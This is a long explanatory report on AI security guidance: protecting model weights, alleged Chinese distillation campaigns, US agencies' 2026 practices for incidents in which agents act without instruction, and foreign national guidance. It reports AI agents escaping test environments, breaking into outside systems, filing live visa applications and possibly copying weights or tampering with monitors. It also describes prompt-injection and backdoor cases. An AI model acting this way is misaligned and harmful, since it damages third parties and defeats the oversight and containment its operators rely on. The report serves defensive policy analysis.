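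The NSA's silence has several possible explanations. The agency may still be writing the guidance, which has no deadline. It may have given the guidance to selected companies in classified form, or it may think its existing publications are enough. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

A presidential order from June 2026 makes private advice more likely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA, acting through its security centre, and other departments 120 days, until October at the latest, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The help may include intelligence on threats, joint test attacks, vetting of staff and better security for data centres. Much of this depends on secrets about a company or its attackers, so a public handbook would be a poor way to deliver it. The order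 also calls for baseline AI security practices, but these are for the government's own national security bodies.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study is the most detailed public treatment of model theft. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is meant to protect against a more capable attacker than the one before and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

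| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; least privilege; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; an insider threat programme |
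| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that of top secret intelligence |

The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

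The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. If they fill two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the storage system, copying them would take at least 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this incredibly useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously hinder legitimate work.

The experts agreed more about confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. Many saw it as an important next step, although it was not ready for everyday use with large models in mid-2024.

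The specialists broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to which measures come first, but weaker evidence that a company with all the SL4 measures would stop an intelligence service.

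### Where companies stand

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It expected that companies would need research on new hardware and probably help from the national security community.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is the first attempt at a standard for SL5, the top level. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and warns that developers have to start now to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's July 2026 report on training methods says the measures at lower levels resemble practices most frontier developers "might already be implementing". But companies' actual levels aren't public, as a speaker notes in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The speaker also says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. Several developers have published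 their own security tiers, but these mostly show what a company intends to do.

In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach SL5, RAND's lead author expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. If so, a company could keep all its SL3 measures and still become vulnerable to the criminals those measures are meant to stop.

### Why a vault doesn't stop distillation

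Even perfect protection of a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to the model has to send customers the model's answers. A competitor can collect these answers through ordinary accounts or an intermediary, preferably with the reasoning behind them, discard the bad ones and train its own model on the rest.

The limit on outgoing data hardly helps, because text is compact. A billion tokens of English take up about four gigabytes, which could be sent in little more than an hour at the limit of one megabyte per second. The developer can't simply close the connection, because it also carries answers to paying customers.

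According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged in April 2026 that models copied this way lack the full capabilities of the US originals. He also warned that a copier can leave out the original's safeguards.

### The White House memorandum of April 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic traced them to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough that many could look like ordinary customers.

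Kratsios responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He promised that the government would share information with US companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the memorandum's steps were reasonable and would make some difference, but he found them underwhelming and compared them to the ineffective US responses to 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. His main complaint was that the memorandum left out export controls on advanced chips, which he considers the government's most effective tool. He cited as evidence DeepSeek's V4 model, which came out late after the company tried and failed to train it on Chinese chips. This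 shows that chips matter to Chinese developers, but not that tighter controls would reduce distillation, because a developer that is short of chips has more reason to save computing power by copying.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* is more hopeful and sees the memorandum as groundwork for penalties. The day before the memorandum's release, a House committee advanced a bill under which the government would publish a list of companies that extract US models and could impose sanctions on them. The article argues that leaving sanctions optional gives Washington something to bargain with. But it accepts that neither the memorandum nor the bill would deter anyone until the government used its powers or credibly threatened to.

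### The advisory of 8 September 2026

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware.

| Company | Alleged period | US models named include | Model or ability it allegedly improved |
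| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

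According to the agencies, the companies reach US models through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also reports the allegation that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

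The NSA, FBI and CISA argue that distillation is a security problem as well as a commercial one. According to the NSA's announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, distillation lets Chinese developers close the gap with US models cheaply, and better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

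The allegations are unusually specific, but the evidence behind them isn't public. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies find the answers useful, but not how much of a model's ability came from those answers. As SecureWorld points out, the claim about the Chinese government's awareness is also an inference, and it is much weaker than a claim that the state directed the campaigns.

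Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. This possible error doesn't refute the main allegation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made separately, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

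ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions. According to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026), none of the six was publicly known to have rebutted the specific accusations by 10 September.

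### Three groups of countermeasures

The agencies first ask US companies to detect suspicious accounts and requests. Signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, a subscription with far more traffic than one person could generate, and several accounts with similar payment details. Companies have to look at groups of accounts as well as individual ones, because each account may send too few requests to stand out. In Anthropic's case, the average was 670 exchanges per account.

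The second recommendation is that companies subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation. The model might show less of its reasoning, reach the right answer by another route or vary its style. The agencies advise against telling the suspects, because they would switch to a different account if they knew. But the agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes.

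This makes copying less rewarding without cutting anyone off, but a company can easily mistake a large customer or somebody running a benchmark for a distiller. SecureWorld notes that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. The targets may also notice, since the agencies say the Chinese companies use quality checks to detect such defences. Varying a correct answer is probably harder to spot than making it worse, and does less harm to an honest customer.

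The third group is information sharing among model developers, cloud providers and the intermediaries that resell access, since each sees only part of a campaign. Just Security reported in spring 2026 that companies were sharing little about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, because they were unsure what competition law allowed. The article suggests that regulators issue a statement like the one they published on cyber security information in 2014, and that Congress then provide legal protection. The September advisory provides some of the information and best practices that Kratsios had promised, but an advisory cannot impose penalties or change competition law.

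### When is distillation legitimate?

The two governments agree that distillation is a normal research technique. Developers often use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The US agencies object because the Chinese companies allegedly got the answers by breaking the terms of use and by using intermediaries and shared accounts to evade restrictions.

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from each other. The ministry says the US accusations have no legal basis. It also says US companies have distilled Chinese models, and accuses Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies over distillation.

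Many Chinese developers publish their weights under permissive licences, which weakens the comparison, since a US company that trains on those models' answers may be doing only what the owner allows. The ministry's reply also doesn't address the alleged use of intermediaries and shared accounts, which is what the agencies object to.

But the agencies don't apply their own distinction consistently. Their list of models that Moonshot AI distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. Moonshot AI would have needed neither a false account nor an intermediary to use it. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies counted any distillation of a US model by these companies, which somewhat supports the complaint that the agencies are treating an ordinary technique as an attack.

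## What do they ask of companies whose models act outside their instructions?

AI companies have also had incidents more serious than the gym booking. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into real organisations' systems, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. On 16 October, the NSA's security centre, CISA and a centre at the standards institute NIST responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which lists ten voluntary practices.

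NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Developers often remove safeguards in tests to find out what a model can do, so a test laboratory may run a more dangerous version than any customer will use. In its press release, NSA (2026) recommends the practices to every organisation that uses AI, but the parts maker, whose assistant only looks up documents, would have little use for most of them.

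### When the AI system is the source

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of the task or keep people in charge of it. These measures can be explicit or implicit, so if an agent starts writing to a company's customers during a test, the company can't excuse it by saying that nobody had forbidden this. The incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

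NIST already had a definition of a cybersecurity incident, which also appears in US law. It covers violations of law or security policy, and events that, without lawful authority, endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. The system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. The agencies also count it as a control incident when an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or spends money without permission.

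According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it had told to fill in a practice copy of a government form had instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A model that acts on a prompt injection or a planted backdoor is therefore following instructions, even though they came from the wrong person. The agencies don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident, presumably because the company then has to look for an attacker instead of a fault in its own model or controls.

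They also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Three invented cases show where the lines fall:

- A developer asks an agent to test accounting software with dummy data, and the agent pays a real invoice from the company's bank account. This is a control incident, although nobody's computer has come under attack.
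- An agent that compares prices reads a web page with hidden text telling it to send the company's customer list to a stranger, and it does so. This is a cybersecurity incident caused by an attacker.
- An engineer finds that a supposedly isolated test network has had an internet connection for two days. The agent inside never used it. This is a near-miss if the agent could foreseeably have done so.

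The second case would at first look much like a control incident, since the logs would show an agent sending out a customer list that no employee had asked it to send. The company would have to find the hidden text before it could classify the event correctly. A backdoor would be harder to identify because scans often miss backdoors, and a company could easily record a poisoned model's behaviour as uninstructed.

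The NSA's press release uses a looser description, actions that the user did not intend, which would include the customer list. Companies should use the definition in the practices, because it distinguishes the model's own errors from actions an attacker ordered.

### How this departs from the earlier handbooks

Earlier guidance treated an AI system mainly as something to defend. SecurityWeek reported that CISA's first exercise on AI incidents, in 2024, used a definition centred on harm to the AI system, the systems it enables or creates, and the information stored on them. The position was roughly the same in May 2026, when Nelson (2026) gave a presentation to a NIST workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. It described a working definition, shared with CISA's playbook, that applied when the AI was the "victim or target". The agentic guidance had already covered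 agents that misbehave without an attacker, but as one of five groups of risk and without a procedure for handling the results.

Many of the new technical controls are old ones that now also guard against the agent itself. For example, a firewall that kept intruders out of the test network now also has to keep the agent in. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They single out channels through which someone or something could copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored. The two-person vault in the 2024 sheet was meant to stop thieves, but here the agent itself might copy the weights.

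### Ten practices in five stages

The stages follow the usual order of incident management, and the agencies link many of the individual recommendations to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework.

| Stage | Practices | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Limit what an agent can do, and decide beforehand who will act |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Notice an incident, and know that the alarm works |
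| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Stop the agent without losing the explanation |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment | Avoid restarting with the same weakness |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Let others repair the damage and learn from it |

The technical preparation includes least privilege, a short list of permitted network connections and a monitored gateway for all traffic. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, a test environment that the company discards after a run so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one. Agents should get instructions that clearly state the task and its limits. Clear instructions may prevent some incidents, and they make it easier to decide later whether an action was uninstructed.

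Companies should have both people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them. They should use AI testers only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems, since an AI tester can cause a control incident of its own.

Monitoring was a weak point in the summer. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson takes the new practices as a warning against relying on AI alone, but the passage he quotes is about testing the controls, not watching the agents. The fourth practice bears most directly on Painter's point. If an AI monitor has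 to do most of the watching, the company needs to know how often the monitor misses something and whether the agent can interfere with it.

For the response stage, the agencies want mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent, and a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software that enforces it automatically. But a company that shuts down a single-use environment and immediately discards it may lose the evidence it held. The sensible course is to send logs to separate storage throughout the run and to freeze the environment before deleting it.

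### What the organisation has to settle in advance

Technical staff can build most of these controls without anyone's approval. The remaining duties require decisions from managers, and some could cost the company money or embarrass it.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for both control incidents and near-misses. Severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. Some of the ten practices may apply only above a certain severity level. For instance, a company might decide that any contact with an outsider's system is severe, whatever the damage, and that the engineer on duty must stop the test and call an executive. This is much easier to agree on beforehand than during an incident, when stopping may ruin an expensive training run.

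The agencies don't supply a common scale, so two companies can rate the same event differently. A company with a high threshold for counting an event as an incident will record fewer incidents than a stricter competitor whose models behave equally well. Comparing companies' incident counts will be nearly meaningless until there is a shared scale.

The agencies also want drills that cover everything from detection to reporting. The 2024 exercise is a partial precedent. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft site in Virginia to test how they would respond to an incident and share information about it. A drill for a control incident would have to be different, because there is no intruder to lock out and the only people who understand what the agent was doing may be the researchers who want the experiment to continue.

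Companies should also work with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson says these outsiders would assess the controls on agent testing and how well the company monitors it. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI already depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established incident response firms. Those firms probably know more about preserving evidence and tracing an intrusion, but are less likely to know why a model ignored its instructions. A company with a serious incident may therefore need both kinds of organisation. The critics' stronger point is that a handful of small organisations can't examine thousands of possible escapes.

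### Who decides to restart

After an incident, the company should verify and strengthen its containment before it lets agents resume work. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the relevant risks before they decide. This stops a research team with a deadline from deciding alone, and makes it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about the risks.

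Executives also have deadlines, and they usually have more to gain from a restart than anyone else in the company. The arrangement would be safer if the outside auditors had to confirm that the repaired controls work, but the guidance is voluntary, so a company can choose how much authority to give the auditors.

OpenAI had already made a broader proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue training, even if nothing has gone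 wrong. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

### Telling the government and the public

Notifying the government is one of the ten practices, but in October the government was still working out how to receive the reports. Earlier that month, Hoefer writes, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The day before the practices came out, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. Some jurisdictions already required reporting by law, but California officials said the summer's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

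Public reports let other companies check for the same weakness. GovAI, a research organisation, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The voluntary investigations that followed produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. GovAI concludes that existing reporting rules don't reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. Ten more voluntary practices can help willing companies report and investigate incidents well, but they don't require any company to do so.

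Even a company willing to report incidents can report them late. The visa applications date from May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. If the company found them only in the autumn, its monitoring caused the delay, and a stricter reporting rule would have made little difference.

### Do the practices neglect the victims?

Parnes (2026) objected on 3 December that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed" (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*).

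The agencies' eighth practice is to coordinate with affected organisations. Under the second, companies should create channels through which outsiders can report incidents and send information. These channels are useful because the victim may notice an incident before the company does. For example, a hosting company that finds an intruder on its servers could ask an AI developer whether one of the developer's tests was responsible.

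Parnes is right about the balance of power, though. The developer has logs of what its agent did, while the victim sees only what looks like an ordinary break-in and may not know which company to call. All ten practices are tasks for the organisation that runs the agent, and because they are voluntary, the victim can't use them to demand a warning, the logs or payment for repairs. The victim can still follow the usual advice on cybersecurity incidents, since it has experienced one, but it won't learn from that advice what the agent was trying to do.

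### Work the agencies have left for later

NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores and the use of AI to test the defences of critical systems among their areas for future work. Such testing will be difficult to put off for long, because operators of power grids and hospitals have good reason to want it done before attackers run their own tests. For now, the agencies advise against using AI testers wherever a stray action could do harm.

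The practices also do little for agents outside the big laboratories, since the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and everyday agents. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. They also cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm on purpose, it would be acting on instructions, so the new category wouldn't cover it.

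NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes separate plans based on a workshop in May. They include updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A company that an agent breaks into by mistake may not belong to any of these three groups.

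## How does guidance differ outside the Five Eyes countries?

The Dutch intelligence service published five principles for AI security in February 2023, nine months before the Five Eyes agencies released their joint guidelines, and South Korea's spy agency began work on rules for ChatGPT that April. France, Germany, Singapore and China have since written their own guidance. Much of the technical advice is the same everywhere. The countries disagree more about where AI systems may run and what officials may do with them. China also counts it as a security failure when an AI system gives a forbidden answer.

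### Who writes it and for whom

*AI systems* (2023), from the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), is for organisations that develop AI and uses models for image recognition, speech and cyber security as examples. Its principles are to keep data quality high, validate the data, secure the supply chain, make the model robust against attack and keep it auditable. In the Dutch text, the AIVD describes five kinds of attack specific to AI and argues that developers have to plan for security from the start because they can't add it afterwards. The document came out less than three months after ChatGPT, so it is mostly about classification models.

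South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) writes mainly for public bodies. Jung (2023), in *Korea's spy agency to release security guidelines on ChatGPT*, reported that the NIS's first rules were for government departments and agencies. 방 (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*, reported that the NIS opened an AI security centre in February 2025 and planned to issue two more documents in December 2026. One explains how public bodies can attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses. The other, a "playbook", sets out security measures they must take.

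In South Korea, civilian bodies advise companies on AI security. The science ministry issued AI security guidelines in December 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In July 2026 the ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency added a manual on threats and a guide to red teaming, as 방 (2026) reports in *AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"...과기정통부, 매뉴얼 발간*. By September the agency was also drafting guidelines for autonomous agents, according to The News International's *South Korea to develop strict security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* (2026).

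France, Germany and Singapore leave the subject to civilian cyber agencies that don't collect foreign intelligence. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from the French agency ANSSI, makes 35 recommendations to developers, administrators, managers and users. It covers chatbots, document search, summaries and code generation. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident response centre, was still referring readers to the first version, from April 2024, in a summary of threats two years later. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) explains how to put the recommendations into practice but doesn't cover AI agents. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025) analyses cyber risks more generally, to help organisations assess their own.

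Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has written a general overview of generative models and a narrower guide to attacks on language models. It also wrote a paper with France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, on applying zero trust to language models. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported the joint paper's release on 12 August 2025 but named France's data protection authority as the co-author instead of ANSSI.

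The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures. A year later it released a draft addendum on AI agents for public comment. The guidelines and the addendum are both for system owners, the organisations responsible for an AI system.

China's guidance comes from a standards committee, TC260, which works under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The committee published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework is broad and contains few precise tests. The committee sets those out in separate documents on generative AI services, including a national standard in force since November 2025.

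| Country | Issuer | Main documents | Audience | Most distinctive advice | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | ANSSI, a civilian cyber agency | 35 recommendations (April 2024); risk analysis (February 2025) | Developers, administrators, managers and users | Use a specially qualified cloud for sensitive data | Advisory, but a government circular on cloud hosting binds ministries |
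| Germany | BSI, a civilian cyber agency | Zero trust paper with ANSSI (August 2025); guide to evasion attacks (November 2025) | Developers and IT managers who use pre-trained language models | Have people supervise critical decisions | Advisory |
| Netherlands | AIVD, an intelligence service | Five principles (February 2023) | Organisations that develop AI | Build in security from the start | Advisory |
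| South Korea | NIS, an intelligence service | Playbook and red-teaming guide (planned for December 2026) | Public bodies | Match AI and cloud use to the grade of the data | The playbook is to contain mandatory measures |
| Singapore | CSA, a civilian cyber agency | Guidelines (October 2024); draft addendum on agents (October 2025) | System owners | Assess the risks first, then choose controls | Voluntary |
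| China | TC260, a standards committee | Framework 2.0 (September 2025); standard for generative AI services (in force November 2025) | Developers, service providers and users | Test training data and answers for forbidden content | Voluntary in form, but regulators expect public services to meet the standard |

The type of agency that issues guidance is a poor predictor of how strict the guidance is. The Dutch and Korean documents both come from intelligence services, but the Dutch principles are general advice to anyone who builds AI, while the Korean playbook is meant to impose duties. Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) can impose duties because it already oversees the cyber security of public institutions. Regulations of March 2024 (National Intelligence Service, 2024) include one article on which institutions they cover and another on issuing detailed guidelines.

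### Where an AI system may run

French and South Korean guidance addresses which country the servers should be in. The Five Eyes handbooks advise operators to isolate and encrypt their systems but don't cover server location.

ANSSI recommends that organisations using a public cloud choose a provider with the agency's SecNumCloud qualification if the data is sensitive, the system is critical to the business, or its users aren't trusted. To qualify, a provider must meet technical requirements, have its head office in the European Union and keep customers' data there. The aim is partly legal, because a US court could order an American cloud company to hand over a customer's files even if they are stored in Paris.

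ANSSI tells French ministries to apply a rule in the government's 2023 cloud circular, which requires such protection for especially sensitive data. ANSSI also treats a model as being as sensitive as the data that trained it. A ministry that fine-tunes a freely available model on confidential files therefore has to host the new model as carefully as the files.

The strongest models come from American companies, which mostly offer them through their own or other American clouds, so an organisation that follows the advice may have to use a weaker model that it can run itself. Hosting in Europe also does not protect against prompt injection.

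South Korea has been relaxing its rules, which used to require all systems and operating staff to be in the country. As 방 describes it in the September report, the NIS's draft revision replaces three grades of system importance with three grades of data: classified, sensitive and open. For the sensitive and open grades, systems that hold public data would have to stay in Korea, but management systems and staff could be abroad if the NIS could still carry out its security work. Providers could also use international standard encryption such as AES.

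The reasons were partly commercial. According to 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다*, Korea's cloud policy had led to trade friction with the United States and others, while the adoption of AI had greatly increased demand for cloud services. If the strict rule was necessary for security in 2025, it is hard to see what changed in 2026 apart from these pressures. The change is easier to defend on the grounds that the old rule covered a lot of material that didn't need it.

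China restricts models as well as servers. Under a February 2024 TC260 document, companies that build a service on someone else's model may use only a model that has been filed with the authorities. In practice, this keeps most foreign models out of services offered to the public in China.

### What officials may not do with AI

ANSSI is unusually direct about consumer services. It names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity and says that sensitive data must "absolutely not" go to them. This includes classified and restricted documents, protected research, personal data, passwords, and a company's contracts and financial records. ANSSI reasons that customers have no control over the service and must trust the provider to keep each customer's data separate. The guidance also applies to private companies, but it is not binding on them.

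ANSSI also says that an AI system should not be able to automatically make bank transfers, publish content, create privileged accounts or change the network, and that a person has to validate any decision with a major impact. If a system reads uncontrolled material such as e-mail or web pages, the operator should limit or even prohibit the automatic actions it can trigger. ANSSI wrote this two years before the Five Eyes guidance on agents.

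The French rule is easier to apply than the Five Eyes' advice to use agents only for "low-risk" tasks. An organisation can check whether its software can make a payment without approval much more easily than it can check whether purchasing as a whole is low-risk. In the procurement attack described earlier, the French rule would have required an employee to approve the hijacked agent's payment before it reached the bank.

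ANSSI and the BSI kept this approach in their joint paper. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), ANSSI's web page about the paper, summarises the advice as limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical ones under human supervision. Transparency is the hardest of these to achieve. An operator can log what a language model read and which tools it called, but the model's explanation of a decision may not match what produced it.

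ANSSI also strongly recommends that programmers not use AI to write whole blocks of code for cryptography, access rights or the processing of sensitive data. For other code, it wants a ban on running or saving AI output automatically. This advice is becoming dated, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. ANSSI was concerned about unnoticed flaws in modules that protect the rest of a system. That risk remains, but following a ban is now a much greater burden than it was in 2024.

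South Korea instead sorts government data into three grades. 박 (2026) explains in *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대* that "classified" covers information that the law makes secret or closed. "Sensitive" covers information that could harm an agency's work or someone's interests if released, and everything else is "open". The grades replace a uniform policy of separating government networks from the internet, which made most AI services impossible to use.

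The system's weakness is that the officials who grade the data may fear blame for a leak, and those who do tend to grade it too high. This keeps even harmless data away from AI services. The NIS planned to draft more specific rules by the end of 2026, modelled on a US guide from NIST that suggests security levels for particular kinds of government information. Clearer examples should help, but officials will still have a reason to grade too high, because they will be blamed for leaks and not for blocking the use of a chatbot.

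The NIS also reviewed the use and security of AI at about 290 public bodies in the first half of 2026, then began test attacks on 17 that had asked for a check. Because these 17 volunteered, the results may make the public sector look better prepared than it is.

### How technical the advice is

The French guide is the most useful of the six for someone designing a system. Its best advice is about access rights, which the NSA's 2024 sheet covers in little detail. ANSSI strongly recommends training a model only on data that all its users are entitled to see. Unlike a database, a neural network can't check whether a particular engineer may open a particular drawing, because training mixes all the drawings into the same weights.

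The aircraft parts maker therefore shouldn't fine-tune its assistant on drawings from two projects if the engineers on one aren't allowed to see the other's. It can instead keep the drawings in a separate database, which the assistant searches with the permissions of the engineer who is asking. The model then receives only drawings that the engineer could already open.

ANSSI also recommends using the safetensors file format and prohibiting pickle, an older format that can carry executable code. It advises reserving graphics processors for AI systems of the same sensitivity and giving staff a way to keep working if the AI fails. It says operators should log both what the user typed and what the software sent to the model, because the two often differ and investigators need both to reconstruct an attack.

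The BSI's guide covers one group of attacks, "evasion attacks", in more depth. The BSI uses the term more broadly than most specialists do and includes prompt injection. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the guide recommends secure prompts, filters, zero trust and monitoring for anomalies. The BSI says these measures make attacks harder or less damaging, but it doesn't promise immunity. David C made a similar argument when writing for the British centre.

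Singapore's guidance focuses on how to choose among controls. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) asks system owners to assess the risks, decide which matter most given their resources, implement the relevant controls and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its draft on agents applies these steps to an agent's workflow, so that the owner can see where untrusted material enters and what the agent could do with it. This approach partly answers the complaint that the Five Eyes handbooks don't rank their advice.

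Of the six, only China sets pass marks. Under the 2024 TC260 document, a provider must have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A separate automated check covers at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. The provider must also test the model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass.

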